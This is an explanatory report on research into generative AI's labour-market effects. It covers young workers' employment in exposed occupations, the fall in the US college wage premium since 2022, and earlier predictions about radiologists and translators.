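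The 19% is the fall in young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups relative to their employment in the others, not the share of young people who lost a job or the share of jobs that disappeared. It counts some people twice, because a worker who takes a less exposed job instead of an exposed one lowers employment in the first category and raises it in the second. For every 1,000 young workers in the sample in November 2022, about 570 were in the two most exposed groups and 430 in the others. By June 2026 there were about 507 and 473. Suppose that 20 of the 473 would have taken an exposed job if they had found one. If they had, the gap would be only 12%. Those 20 people, about 2% of the young workers, would therefore add seven points to the gap even though all of them are employed.

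The table also shows that employment in the most exposed occupations grew only a little more slowly than average, which is why Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not displaced workers across the economy. The growth itself may be specific to the sample, because firms that survive for five years tend to be doing well. Total employment in these firms rose about twice as fast as in official US payroll figures.

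The gap between more and less exposed occupations is large for people aged 22 to 25, much smaller for those aged 26 to 30, and close to zero for people over 35. Lower demand for the work would presumably not produce this pattern, because companies that needed less accounting, for example, would employ fewer accountants of all ages.

### Fewer young software developers without dismissals

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment of young people has fallen substantially in some occupations, including software development. They also find that firms hired fewer young people into exposed occupations, but that young people in those occupations were no more likely to leave their employer than before.

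As a simplified example, suppose some firms employ 1,000 software developers aged 22 to 25, who all join at 22 and stay. Each year 250 turn 26 and 250 join. If the firms cut the yearly intake by 11%, to about 222, they will have 972 young developers after one year and 890 after four. They will have dismissed nobody, and older developers might not notice a change. As the smaller intakes grow older, the next age group would shrink too, which may partly explain the small gap among people aged 26 to 30.

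A general slowdown in hiring could produce some of the same pattern. Most people enter exposed occupations after university, at 22 or later, whereas many start less exposed jobs at 18. A hiring freeze across all occupations would therefore reduce employment among 22- to 25-year-olds more in exposed jobs, even without AI. In response, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among people aged 18 to 21.

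They also looked at how people use AI in each occupation, based on conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Pasting in a program with an error message and asking Claude to fix it is classified as automation, because the user hands over the task. Writing a database query and asking Claude whether the logic is right is classified as complementary use, because the user still does the task. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less in occupations where automation was one standard deviation more common. Complementary use had no clear relationship with young people's employment, but was associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40. This fits the distinction between substitution and complementarity, although Claude itself classified the conversations, and many of the people asking about code may not be developers.

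Beginners are affected most, possibly because a degree mainly teaches knowledge that is already written down. A new graduate knows standard algorithms, which a language model has also learned, whereas a developer who has spent ten years at a bank knows why its payment system fails at the end of the month, which may not be written down anywhere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that depend more on formal knowledge, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees.

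The effect of AI is also hardest to separate from other causes among software developers. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Interest rates rose from March 2022, and a change in US tax law that year stopped companies from deducting software development costs immediately. Leaving out all computer occupations hardly changes the overall gap between the most and least exposed young workers (19.0 points instead of 19.3), so a slump in technology can't explain the whole pattern. But this is weak evidence about developers themselves, because AI could be responsible for a shortfall of young accountants and still be only a minor cause of the shortfall of young developers.

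### A decline that began before ChatGPT

Frank and colleagues argue that conditions in jobs exposed to AI began to worsen too early for chatbots to be the cause. They used monthly unemployment insurance claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in each broad occupational group. The risk in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and levelled off in the quarters after the release. Computer and mathematical occupations had the largest increase, with the same timing.

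Many new graduates don't appear in unemployment claims because they haven't worked long enough to qualify, so Frank and colleagues also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Before ChatGPT came out, people who graduated in 2021 and 2022 were already entering the most exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes. Graduates of 2023 and 2024 who started in exposed jobs took longer to find their first job than their classmates did, reversing the earlier pattern. But graduates who went into highly paid jobs also took longer than before, which suggests a wider slowdown.

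The payroll data show an early decline too. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, when many office workers could work from home. It has since fallen by about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the first 13 points of this fall, up to about November 2022, only reversed the pandemic boom. A return to normal should have ended there, but the decline continued for more than three years and took relative employment 17 points below its 2018–19 level.

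The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The decline began before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT didn't cause the first part of it, and November 2022 is a poor dividing line between periods with and without AI. The early start doesn't show what caused the later part of the decline. Frank and colleagues' unemployment comparison ends in 2024, but the payroll gap widened further in 2025 and 2026, as AI systems became much better at office work.

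The speed of the later decline is also hard to explain by AI, because few companies could have reorganised their work around chatbots by early 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, suggest that some employers stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. If those employers expected too much of AI, they may start hiring again. The data can't confirm this explanation, but if it is right, employers' expectations affected young people's jobs before the technology did.

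### Education and interest rates

Occupations exposed to AI also differ from others in many other ways, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most and least exposed groups again after adjusting for some of these differences. They did this for firms they could follow since 2018 and for the larger set they could follow since 2021. The table shows how much more slowly employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew in the most exposed group than in the least exposed between November 2022 and June 2026.

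| Adjustment | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points | 19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points | 17.4 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points | 18.5 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points | 5.9 points |
| All three | 8.0 points | 5.1 points |

Interest rates make little difference to the gap. Higher rates hurt construction most, and construction is among the work least exposed to AI. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. But the measure of interest-rate sensitivity comes from years before 2020 and mostly reflects effects on goods-producing industries, so it could miss a software company that hired freely when investors' money was cheap.

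Adjusting for education makes much more difference, cutting the gap by half or more, and what remains could be due to chance. For firms followed since 2018, the 95% confidence interval runs from a gap of about 20 points to a slight advantage for the most exposed group. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, employment of young people fell overall, and exposure to AI made less difference than in the full sample. Young people may therefore be having trouble getting graduate jobs in general, perhaps because the pandemic disrupted their education.

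Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the adjustment may remove part of the effect they are trying to measure. If AI replaces knowledge that people learn at university, it will hurt occupations with many graduates, and adjusting for education will hide that harm. They treat the two figures, 18 and 9 points, as the ends of a range. They also find that among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment of young people fell in the most exposed and rose in the least exposed, which a general problem with graduate jobs wouldn't explain.

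This is a reasonable reply, but the range leaves unclear how much of young people's difficulty in office work is related to AI exposure, which matters for the value of a degree. AI exposure could account for most of the difficulty if the figure is 18 points, but something else that affects graduates could be equally important if it is 9. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that neither figure is an estimate of what AI caused.

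### A smaller gap in national surveys

The sample of ADP customers overrepresents manufacturers and large firms, and includes very few firms with fewer than ten employees. The American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau, covers the whole population. Between 2022 and 2024, it shows a gap of 2.2 points between the most and least exposed young workers, which could be due to chance. The gap in the ADP data for the same period is 13.2 points.

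But the two sources almost agree in professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 21 and 23 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the ADP data show a gap of 7 points, while in the national survey the most exposed young workers did 25 points better than the least exposed. Part of the difference may come from the survey, because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the answers in 2024. Without weights, the survey's overall gap is 4.7 points, still far below 13.2.

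An office clerk in a hospital has the same exposure score as one in an insurance company, so if AI alone determined how many clerks employers need, young clerks would be losing ground in both places. Hospitals and public agencies may adopt AI more slowly, or demand for their services may be growing fast enough to keep clerks busy. Either way, the 19% shouldn't be applied to all young Americans in exposed occupations.

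Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) give another reason for caution in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the new version. The headline result of the earlier versions was a set of estimates comparing occupations within the same firm. These estimates still point in the same direction, but improvements to the data made them more sensitive to the choice of method.

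### Employers that use AI and employers that don't

If AI is why firms hire fewer young people, firms that use it should cut back more than firms that don't. ADP's data can't be used to test this because the firms are anonymous, but Denmark has better data. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The survey covered 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, lawyers, journalists, accountants and teachers.

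In Denmark, two years after ChatGPT's release, earnings and hours had changed no differently for workers who used chatbots than for similar workers who didn't. The estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects above 2%. Employment of young people in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as it did in the United States. But it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't, even when the employer also provided its own chatbot and training.

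This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the decline up to 2024. Denmark is a good place to look for an effect, since its workers use chatbots about as much as Americans do, and its employers can hire and dismiss people easily. Where employers encouraged chatbots and provided both a chatbot and training, 93% of workers had used one at work, compared with about 40% where the employer did nothing. The comparison has two weaknesses. Even at the workplaces with the most support, only 28% of workers used a chatbot every day, which may be too few to change how many juniors a firm needs. Workplaces also affect each other, so if a law firm with chatbots wins clients from one without them, the second firm may hire fewer juniors because of AI it doesn't use.

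Hosseini and Lichtinger found the opposite in the United States, using LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements from about 281,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised a job for someone to build generative AI into its work, and 10,433 firms had done so by March 2025. Junior employment at adopters followed the same trend as at other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters, mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors, while senior employment kept growing.

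Different definitions of adoption may explain much of the disagreement. An employer that encourages staff to use a chatbot may still need all of them, but one that recruits a specialist to redesign its work around AI probably expects to need fewer people for some tasks. Only 3.7% of the American firms met this stricter definition, though they employed 16% of the workers. These firms may also differ from others in ways that affected junior hiring after 2022. Hosseini and Lichtinger checked whether they reacted more strongly to interest rates and found no sign that they did.

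An effect should also appear early in Norway, where 35% of workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe, compared with 15% in the EU (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026). Researchers there compared 22- to 25-year-olds in more and less exposed occupations before and after ChatGPT's release, much as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did, and found that AI was not yet displacing these young workers.

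### The whole US labour market

The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks AI's effects on all American workers. For its first report, its researchers measured how the mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, as they explain in an article for Brookings. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the most vulnerable occupations' share of employment should have shrunk, but they found that the labour market was broadly stable. The lab's update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

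This doesn't contradict the payroll study. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of ADP's sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. Even if AI caused the entire shortfall, the missing workers would amount to only about 1% of total employment. A change that small, spread over three and a half years, could easily go undetected among other shifts between occupations.

Studies of unemployment give mixed results. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland paper, finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. The rise comes from workers taking longer to find new jobs rather than losing jobs faster, which matches the payroll data. However, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no significant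 rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one didn't change the result.

Both can be right if graduates who fail to get an exposed job take a different one. An economics graduate who works in a café, for example, counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's data. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, offers some support for this explanation. Among new graduates from the majors most exposed to AI, it reports a fall of 5 percentage points in initial employment and a larger fall in earnings, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors.

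The national figures for late 2026 are just as hard to interpret. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that unemployment fell to 4.0%, but only because some 178,000 people left the labour force. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics argued that hiring had stalled because hardly anyone was left to hire, but wages grew more slowly than inflation, which makes his explanation less convincing.

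A single month is also weak evidence, because the first estimate can change. PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026) reported a first estimate of 165,000 jobs added in October. A month later, the government lowered its figures for September and October by a combined 78,000.

White-collar employment looks weaker than total employment. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report estimates that white-collar employment is 1.5 million below where it would be had it kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, and says that companies are failing to hire rather than laying people off. This estimate assumes that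 the growth would have continued without AI. The report names higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Companies announced more than 150,000 layoffs in the United States in October 2025 and attributed about 50,000 of them to AI, according to MIT FutureTech's *Here’s a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025). It adds that such statements don't settle how much AI is to blame.

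Companies have reasons to misstate why they cut jobs. Investors may prefer to hear that AI has made staff unnecessary than that sales are poor or that managers hired too many people in 2021. Critics call it "AI washing" when a company blames AI for cuts it made for other reasons. A company might also avoid mentioning AI so as not to alarm its remaining employees. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon announced more than 30,000 job cuts between October 2025 and January 2026 while investing heavily in AI, but said that it wanted to reduce bureaucracy. Outsiders can't easily check either explanation, and a single decision can have several causes.

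Even honest layoff announcements would miss most of what the payroll data show, because a firm that cuts graduate recruitment from 50 a year to 40 doesn't report the difference as layoffs. Counts of layoffs attributed to AI may therefore be too high for the jobs they cover and still leave out the young people AI affects most.

### Which expectations the evidence can test

The payroll data are most relevant to expectations about first jobs in the next few years. In Gallup's survey of American employers, more said AI had increased entry-level hiring than said it had reduced it. The ADP data don't support an overall increase, since employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 2% while total employment in the same firms rose by 6%. The data so far are consistent with the direction of Dario Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs by 2030, but the 11% fall in the more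 exposed occupations is far less than half, and unemployment is well below the 10–20% he mentioned.

Most software engineers in Giray and colleagues' survey felt their own jobs were safe but expected fewer jobs in their profession. For both to be right, employers would have to hire less without dismissing more people.

In a Gallup survey, 46% of Americans said AI will make degrees less important by 2031, and it is too early to tell whether they are right. The young people missing from exposed occupations would often have been graduates, so their degrees may be leading to fewer jobs. But employers could hire fewer people and still require a degree for the remaining jobs. Payroll records without information on each worker's education can't show which is happening.

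Pew's questions about lawyers, teachers and other professions are even harder to check against the payroll data, because they concern the next 20 years. People answered in 2024, and the data end less than two years later. Total employment in exposed occupations has not yet fallen in those data, but that is compatible with almost any outcome by 2044. If firms keep hiring fewer beginners, they will have fewer experienced lawyers and engineers to choose from in the 2040s. That could lead to a shortage, depending on how much of experienced workers' jobs AI can do by then.

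## The fall in the US college wage premium since 2022

American graduates earned about 87% more per hour than other workers in 2022 and about 78% more in 2026, according to a working paper by the economists José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín. The economists link roughly 28% of the fall to generative AI but call the evidence "noncausal" in the paper's abstract, which is reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026).

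The pay data come from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. The College Investor's *The College Wage Premium Just Fell To Its Mid-1990s Level* (2026) reports that the three economists compared workers aged 16 to 64 who have at least a bachelor's degree with all other workers in that age range. The graduates include surgeons and lawyers with postgraduate degrees, while the other group includes electricians, people with two-year degrees, university dropouts and teenagers with weekend jobs.

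On this measure, the premium was about 51% in 1979 and peaked in the mid-2010s. After inflation, graduates' hourly pay fell by about 2% between 2022 and 2026, the first such fall in data going back to 1979, while other workers' pay rose by about 3.3%. The premium would now be about 83% if only graduates' pay had changed, and about 81% if only other workers' pay had changed. More than half of the fall in the premium therefore came from higher pay for people without degrees, so an explanation has to account for their gains as well as graduates' losses.

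### How much of the fall AI exposure could explain

Economists usually measure the premium in logarithms. In 2022, graduates earned 1.87 times as much as other workers, a log premium of 0.626. By 2026, the log premium had fallen by 0.051 to 0.575.

To estimate AI's part in this, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín used the exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues. In 2022, the average graduate worked in an occupation that scored 0.473, compared with 0.302 for other workers. They estimated that between 2022 and 2026, pay in a fully exposed occupation fell by 0.086 in logs, or about 8%, relative to pay in an occupation with no exposure.

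| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure gap between graduates and others | 0.473 − 0.302 | 0.171 |
| Effect of that gap on the log premium | 0.171 × (−0.086) | −0.0147 |
| Share of the total fall | 0.0147 / 0.051 | about 29% |

The abstract's 28% differs only because of rounding. The College Investor gives a range of 28% to 32%, which it rounds up to a third in its headline. Without the effect of AI exposure, the premium would have fallen to about 80% instead of 78%, so exposure accounts for two to three percentage points of the nine-point fall.

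The share is modest partly because many people without degrees also do exposed work. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reports that 37% of workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations have no bachelor's degree. Office and administrative support, which employs 11% of workers, is nearly as exposed as business, legal and engineering work. If AI lowers a payroll clerk's pay as much as an accountant's, pay falls for workers with and without degrees, and the premium changes much less than either wage.

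### What could make the 28% wrong

The calculation uses occupations with little exposure to AI to estimate what would have happened to exposed occupations without it. It would overstate AI's share of the fall if something else slowed pay growth in exposed occupations after 2022. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) warns that exposed occupations may also be more sensitive to the economic cycle. It cites research in which job advertisements in highly exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and then fell about equally for junior and senior roles. If higher interest rates led companies to cut spending on consultants and software, pay growth in those fields would have slowed even without AI.

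*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026), a companion paper by the same three economists, tests some of these alternatives. It finds that pay in more exposed occupations fell relative to pay in less exposed ones, after the two had followed similar paths from 2018 to 2022. The paper compares occupations within the same industry and year, so a slump that hit a whole industry equally could not produce this result. The finding also holds after adjusting for how often employers in each occupation offered remote work before ChatGPT.

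A shock that hits only the exposed occupations within an industry could still mislead the three economists, who have become more cautious about claiming causation. *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025), an earlier version of the companion paper, claimed "causal evidence" in its first sentence. The August 2026 version says the results can be read as causal only if any remaining shocks after 2022 are unrelated to exposure, which no test can fully establish.

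The estimated wage effect also depends on how researchers weight the data. The companion paper gives extra weight to occupations whose exposure is unusual for their type, so that exposed and unexposed jobs are more alike in other ways. With these weights, its average estimate for 2023 to 2025 is −0.078, close to the −0.086 in the premium paper. Without them it is −0.021, and with another way of calculating them it is −0.116. Using the last two figures in the table above would change AI's share of the fall from 29% to 7% and 39% respectively. These shares are rough, because the companion paper covers only some office industries, but they show how uncertain a figure like 28% is.

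Other errors would make the share too small. The calculation counts lower pay within exposed occupations, but not the loss to graduates who can't get jobs there and take worse-paid ones elsewhere. *Graduating into Disruption* reports that initial earnings fell by 13% among new graduates from the majors most exposed to AI, partly for this reason. Those graduates may also push down pay in jobs that AI barely affects by competing for them. That would narrow the difference between exposed and unexposed occupations and make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

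### Demand for graduates, calculated from supply and pay

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín also conclude that employers' demand for graduates has fallen relative to demand for other workers. They reach this conclusion with a standard model of the labour market, which Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, describes as a race between the supply of educated workers and the technologies that require them. In a simplified form, the model is

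log premium = (*D* − log of the ratio of graduates to other workers) / *σ*

where *D* is relative demand for graduates and *σ* measures how easily employers can replace one group with the other. More graduates lower the premium, and more demand raises it. Nobody observes *D* directly, so economists work it out from the other terms:

change in *D* = *σ* × change in log premium + change in log ratio of graduates to others

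If *σ* were 2 and the log ratio of graduates to others had risen by 0.08 between 2022 and 2026, demand would have changed by 2 × (−0.051) + 0.08 = −0.022, a fall of about 2%. If the log ratio had instead risen by 0.12, the same fall in the premium would mean that demand grew by about 2%. Using actual figures for supply, the three economists find that demand fell in every year from 2022 to 2026, according to The College Investor.

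They call this the first sustained fall in a series that begins in 1914, but the early part of such a series has large gaps. Katz's version, which also starts in 1914, uses a 1915 census of Iowa and then national census data from 1940. If the new paper uses the same early sources, it could not have detected a four-year fall in the 1920s.

A more important limitation is that *D* includes everything that changes relative pay except the numbers of workers. For example, a rise in the minimum wage would narrow the pay gap, which would count as lower demand for graduates in the model. Katz names unions and minimum wages among the forces that shape pay differences. A fall in *D* therefore does not necessarily mean that employers have less use for graduates.

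### A premium that stopped growing before ChatGPT

The premium was no longer rising when ChatGPT came out. *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium* (Bengali, Valletta and Zhao, 2025) uses annual survey data from the early 1960s to 2023 and finds that growth in the premium stalled after the early 2000s. It attributes this mainly to new technology no longer favouring graduates as strongly as it had in the 1980s and 1990s. *What happened to the college wage premium?* (McKay, 2025) likewise attributes the stagnation to slower growth in demand for graduates relative to workers with a high school education.

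Katz dates the change later, finding that the premium grew until 2015 and has been flat since. Both dates are well before generative AI could have affected pay. He also finds that the standard model predicts a higher premium in the 2020s than workers received, especially after the pandemic.

The premium may have been unstable even while it was flat. In the decades when it rose, demand for graduates grew fast enough to more than offset their growing number. Once demand stops growing, each further increase in the share of graduates lowers the premium. The Cleveland Fed's *Demand for College Labor in the 21st Century* (2025) predicted this without assuming any effect from AI. With *σ* at 2 and constant demand, a rise of about 10% in the ratio of graduates to others over four years would produce the whole nine-point fall. The finding that demand fell every year suggests that the ratio rose by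 less than that, so growing supply probably explains only part of the fall.

In *New Technologies and the College Premium*, Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2025) suggest why demand for graduates might weaken. In their model, graduates learn to use new technologies faster than other workers, but this advantage fades as the technologies become standardised. In the 1990s, for example, a shop needed a programmer to build a website, but today a shop assistant can set one up from a template. The premium rises when new technologies arrive faster than old ones become easy to use, and falls when they arrive more slowly.

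*The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* uses text data on new technologies and the skills that employers wanted for them. The data show that technologies need fewer graduates as they age, and that the creation of new technologies sped up from the 1970s and slowed in the 2000s. In the 2026 version, the paper's model produces a 32% rise in the college premium that begins to reverse in the 2010s. NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026) describes a related study in which the extra pay for new kinds of work also fades as the work gets older.

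This theory fits a slow decline better than a sharp one after 2022. Generative AI is a new technology, so the theory seems to predict that it raises demand for graduates at first, while they are the ones who know how to use it. Chatbots may be an exception because people can use them in ordinary language, which would leave graduates with little early advantage.

### Higher pay for people without degrees

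A tight labour market is the most obvious explanation for other workers' gains. After the pandemic, restaurants, shops and warehouses had trouble filling jobs, so workers who could easily find another job were in a good position to ask for more pay. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) cites research by David Autor and others showing that pay rose most for low-skilled workers, especially those who changed jobs, and adds that AI did not cause this.

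The timing fits only part of the fall. That research appeared in 2023, so some of the gains it describes came before 2022 and had already lowered the premium to 87%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that hiring and departures have both fallen since 2022 across all age groups and levels of AI exposure. Workers with few outside offers can't easily bid up their pay, yet the premium apparently kept falling.

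A change in who graduates can also lower the premium without changing anyone's pay. Suppose 30 graduates earn $40 an hour, and among 70 people without degrees, 10 earn $26 and 60 earn $20. The premium is 92%. If the 10 who earn $26 get degrees but no raise, average pay falls to $36.50 for graduates and $20 for everyone else, and the premium drops to about 83%.

Guanziroli, Jou and Rache (2026), in *Why is the College Premium Falling?*, found something similar in Brazil. The college premium fell there because more graduates came from newer, lower-ranked universities, even though the returns to skill rose by 24% over 16 years. In the United States, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by Bharat Chandar, a member of their team, who attributes a sizable share of the premium's slower growth in recent decades to declining average skills among graduates. But this can't be the main cause of the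 fall since 2022. In the example, average pay drops in both groups, whereas average pay for Americans without degrees actually rose. The share of graduates also changes too slowly to have such a large effect in four years.

Economist Tyler Cowen introduced the new paper on his blog, Marginal Revolution, with the comment "I do not see AI as driving these changes". He gave no reasons, but the paper's estimate partly supports him, since it leaves about 70% of the fall to other causes. The unemployment data are mixed. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, reports that unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, and says that AI may be part of the reason. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* found that unemployment among graduates from occupations exposed to AI rose by about half a percentage point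 relative to graduates from less exposed ones. But Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise among recent graduates in the summer of 2026. Most plausibly, the premium had stalled and was already vulnerable, higher pay for less educated workers started to reduce it, and AI added to the fall by an amount that nobody can yet measure well.

### Lower wages in one study and fewer young workers in another

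If AI reduces demand for a type of work, employers can pay less for it, employ fewer people to do it, or both. The companion paper finds lower pay in exposed occupations and no detectable change in employment. The ADP payroll study finds a large shortfall in young workers' employment and little change in pay.

The companion paper uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of wages and employment by occupation and industry from 2018 to 2025, and a database from the company Revelio. Revelio builds job histories from online CVs and professional profiles and adds wages from advertisements and other sources. The paper covers only industries that rely heavily on office work, such as information, finance and professional services. The table compares occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure with those at the 10th, except in the ADP column.

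| | ADP payroll records | Official wage survey | Revelio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industries | All | Mainly office work | Mainly office work |
| Latest data | June 2026 | 2025 | June 2026 |
| Pay measure | Base salary | Median hourly wage | Estimated starting wage |
| Pay in exposed occupations | Little difference | 4.9% lower | 10.8% lower |
| Jobs in exposed occupations | 19% shortfall at ages 22–25, little difference over 35 | No detectable change at all ages combined | Fewer moves to other employers |

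The sources disagree about employment mostly because they cover different age groups. The official wage survey doesn't separate workers by age, so it could easily miss a shortfall among the youngest, who are a small part of the workforce.

It could also miss a much larger change. The companion paper's average employment estimate for 2023 to 2025 is −0.188, with a standard error of 0.177. For the comparison in the table, that is a fall of about 11%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 28% to a rise of about 10%. "No detectable change" therefore doesn't rule out substantial job losses.

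The two studies also differ less on pay than they first appear to, at least for people who stay with the same employer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that these workers' real base pay grew more slowly in exposed occupations, at all ages. They call the difference small compared with the roughly 20-point gap in young people's employment, but a 5% pay difference would also be small by that standard. Their data exclude bonuses, overtime, commissions and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs, so employers could have cut pay in ways the data don't show.

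The findings on starting pay are harder to reconcile. In the ADP data, young recruits' starting pay shows no clear relationship with AI exposure, and older recruits' pay rose slightly faster in exposed occupations. In the Revelio data, starting pay fell by about 7.5% in exposed junior positions and 3.2% in mid-level ones, with no clear effect in senior ones. Starting pay in the exposed junior positions fell for workers over 40 as well as for younger workers.

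ADP records what employers actually paid, whereas Revelio estimates most starting wages from details such as employer, job title and place. But poor estimates can't fully explain the conflict, because advertised wages, which Revelio doesn't estimate, also fell by 8.7%. The choice of industries may matter more. The companion paper finds the largest falls in information, finance and professional services, and no clear fall in administrative services, so a sample that includes factories and hospitals would probably show a smaller fall. Firm size makes the conflict harder to explain, because pay fell most in firms with more than 250 employees, which are overrepresented in the ADP sample. Comparing new recruits' actual salaries within the same office industries would help resolve the conflict.

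The same process could explain both sets of results. Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, so they may respond to AI first by hiring fewer beginners. With fewer openings, experienced workers get fewer outside offers and have less power to negotiate a raise. In the Revelio data, direct moves between employers fell by 2.8 percentage points in exposed occupations, more than a quarter of their earlier rate, while moves out of work hardly changed.

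Azar and colleagues also find that workers' decisions to leave became less sensitive to pay. In the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI, 1% lower pay raised the rate of leaving by about 5% before ChatGPT, but only about 3% afterwards. Employers can save money by paying less when fewer workers leave as a result. This could mean that AI has strengthened employers' bargaining position, or simply that demand for the work has fallen. The data are consistent with both explanations.

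### What a 78% premium means for someone choosing college

A degree may raise a particular student's pay by less than the 78% premium, because people who graduate tend to have had better school results and richer parents than those who don't, and many would have earned more anyway. For example, if people without degrees earn $20 an hour on average and graduates earn $35.60, the premium is 78%. But if those graduates would have earned $26 without going to college, their degrees raised their pay by only 37%.

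The 78% premium also leaves out the price of a degree and the pay that students give up while they study. The College Investor puts the average federal student debt at $39,547 per borrower. People who borrow for a degree but never finish it count as workers without one, so their losses don't reduce the premium. Someone choosing between university and an electrician's apprenticeship also needs to know what electricians earn, rather than the average for everyone without a degree.

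New graduates have little effect on the national premium because they are a small share of all working graduates. If people work from 22 to 64, those who graduated after ChatGPT's release make up less than a tenth of the total. *Graduating into Disruption* found that graduates in the most exposed majors earned 13% less than they otherwise would have. Even if that were true of everyone who graduated after ChatGPT's release, the national premium would drop by only about two percentage points. It could therefore stay high for years while a degree raised the newest graduates' earnings much less, or stay low after their prospects had improved.

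The premium also grows over a career. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) cites research by the economist David Deming, who found that it rises from 27% at age 25 to 60% at age 55, mainly because graduates move into professional jobs where pay increases more with experience. These figures use a different comparison from the 78%, but they show that much of the return comes late. An 18-year-old who enrolled in 2026 will turn 55 in 2063, and the value of the degree will depend on whether those professional jobs still exist and their pay still rises with experience.

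## Radiologists and translators, two professions predicted to decline

In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would interpret medical images better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most, according to Fortune (2026). Ten years later, American radiologists are scarce and very well paid. People in the translation industry have speculated about being replaced since Google Translate came out in 2006, according to Michigan Public (2024). Translators have done much worse than radiologists, and their pay and share of US jobs have both fallen.

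### Hinton's prediction and his advice

Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction that software would read images better than doctors from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction seemed compelling at the time because deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, had just made great progress in recognising images. The advice needs further assumptions, because a hospital with excellent software still needs radiologists if they also do other work, if the law requires a doctor to sign the report, or if faster readings lead other doctors to order many more scans.

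Hinton partly conceded this in 2025. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*, he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, and he now expects radiologists to work with AI. The correction is reasonable, but students had already heard his earlier advice.

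Many medical students took such warnings seriously. Sit, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) surveyed 484 British medical students, and 49% said AI made them less likely to consider radiology. Gong, Nugent and colleagues (2019) surveyed 322 Canadian medical students. About a sixth of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said they wouldn't consider it because they feared AI would displace them. Both surveys recorded stated intentions, and students with strong views about AI may have been more likely to respond.

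A mistake had serious consequences because training takes so long. An American radiologist needs at least four years of medical school and five of further training, so someone who started medical school in 2016 could not have practised independently before 2025. One doctor, who was in college when Hinton spoke and went into radiology anyway, wrote in The New Republic in 2024 that Hinton had predicted the job would be obsolete by then.

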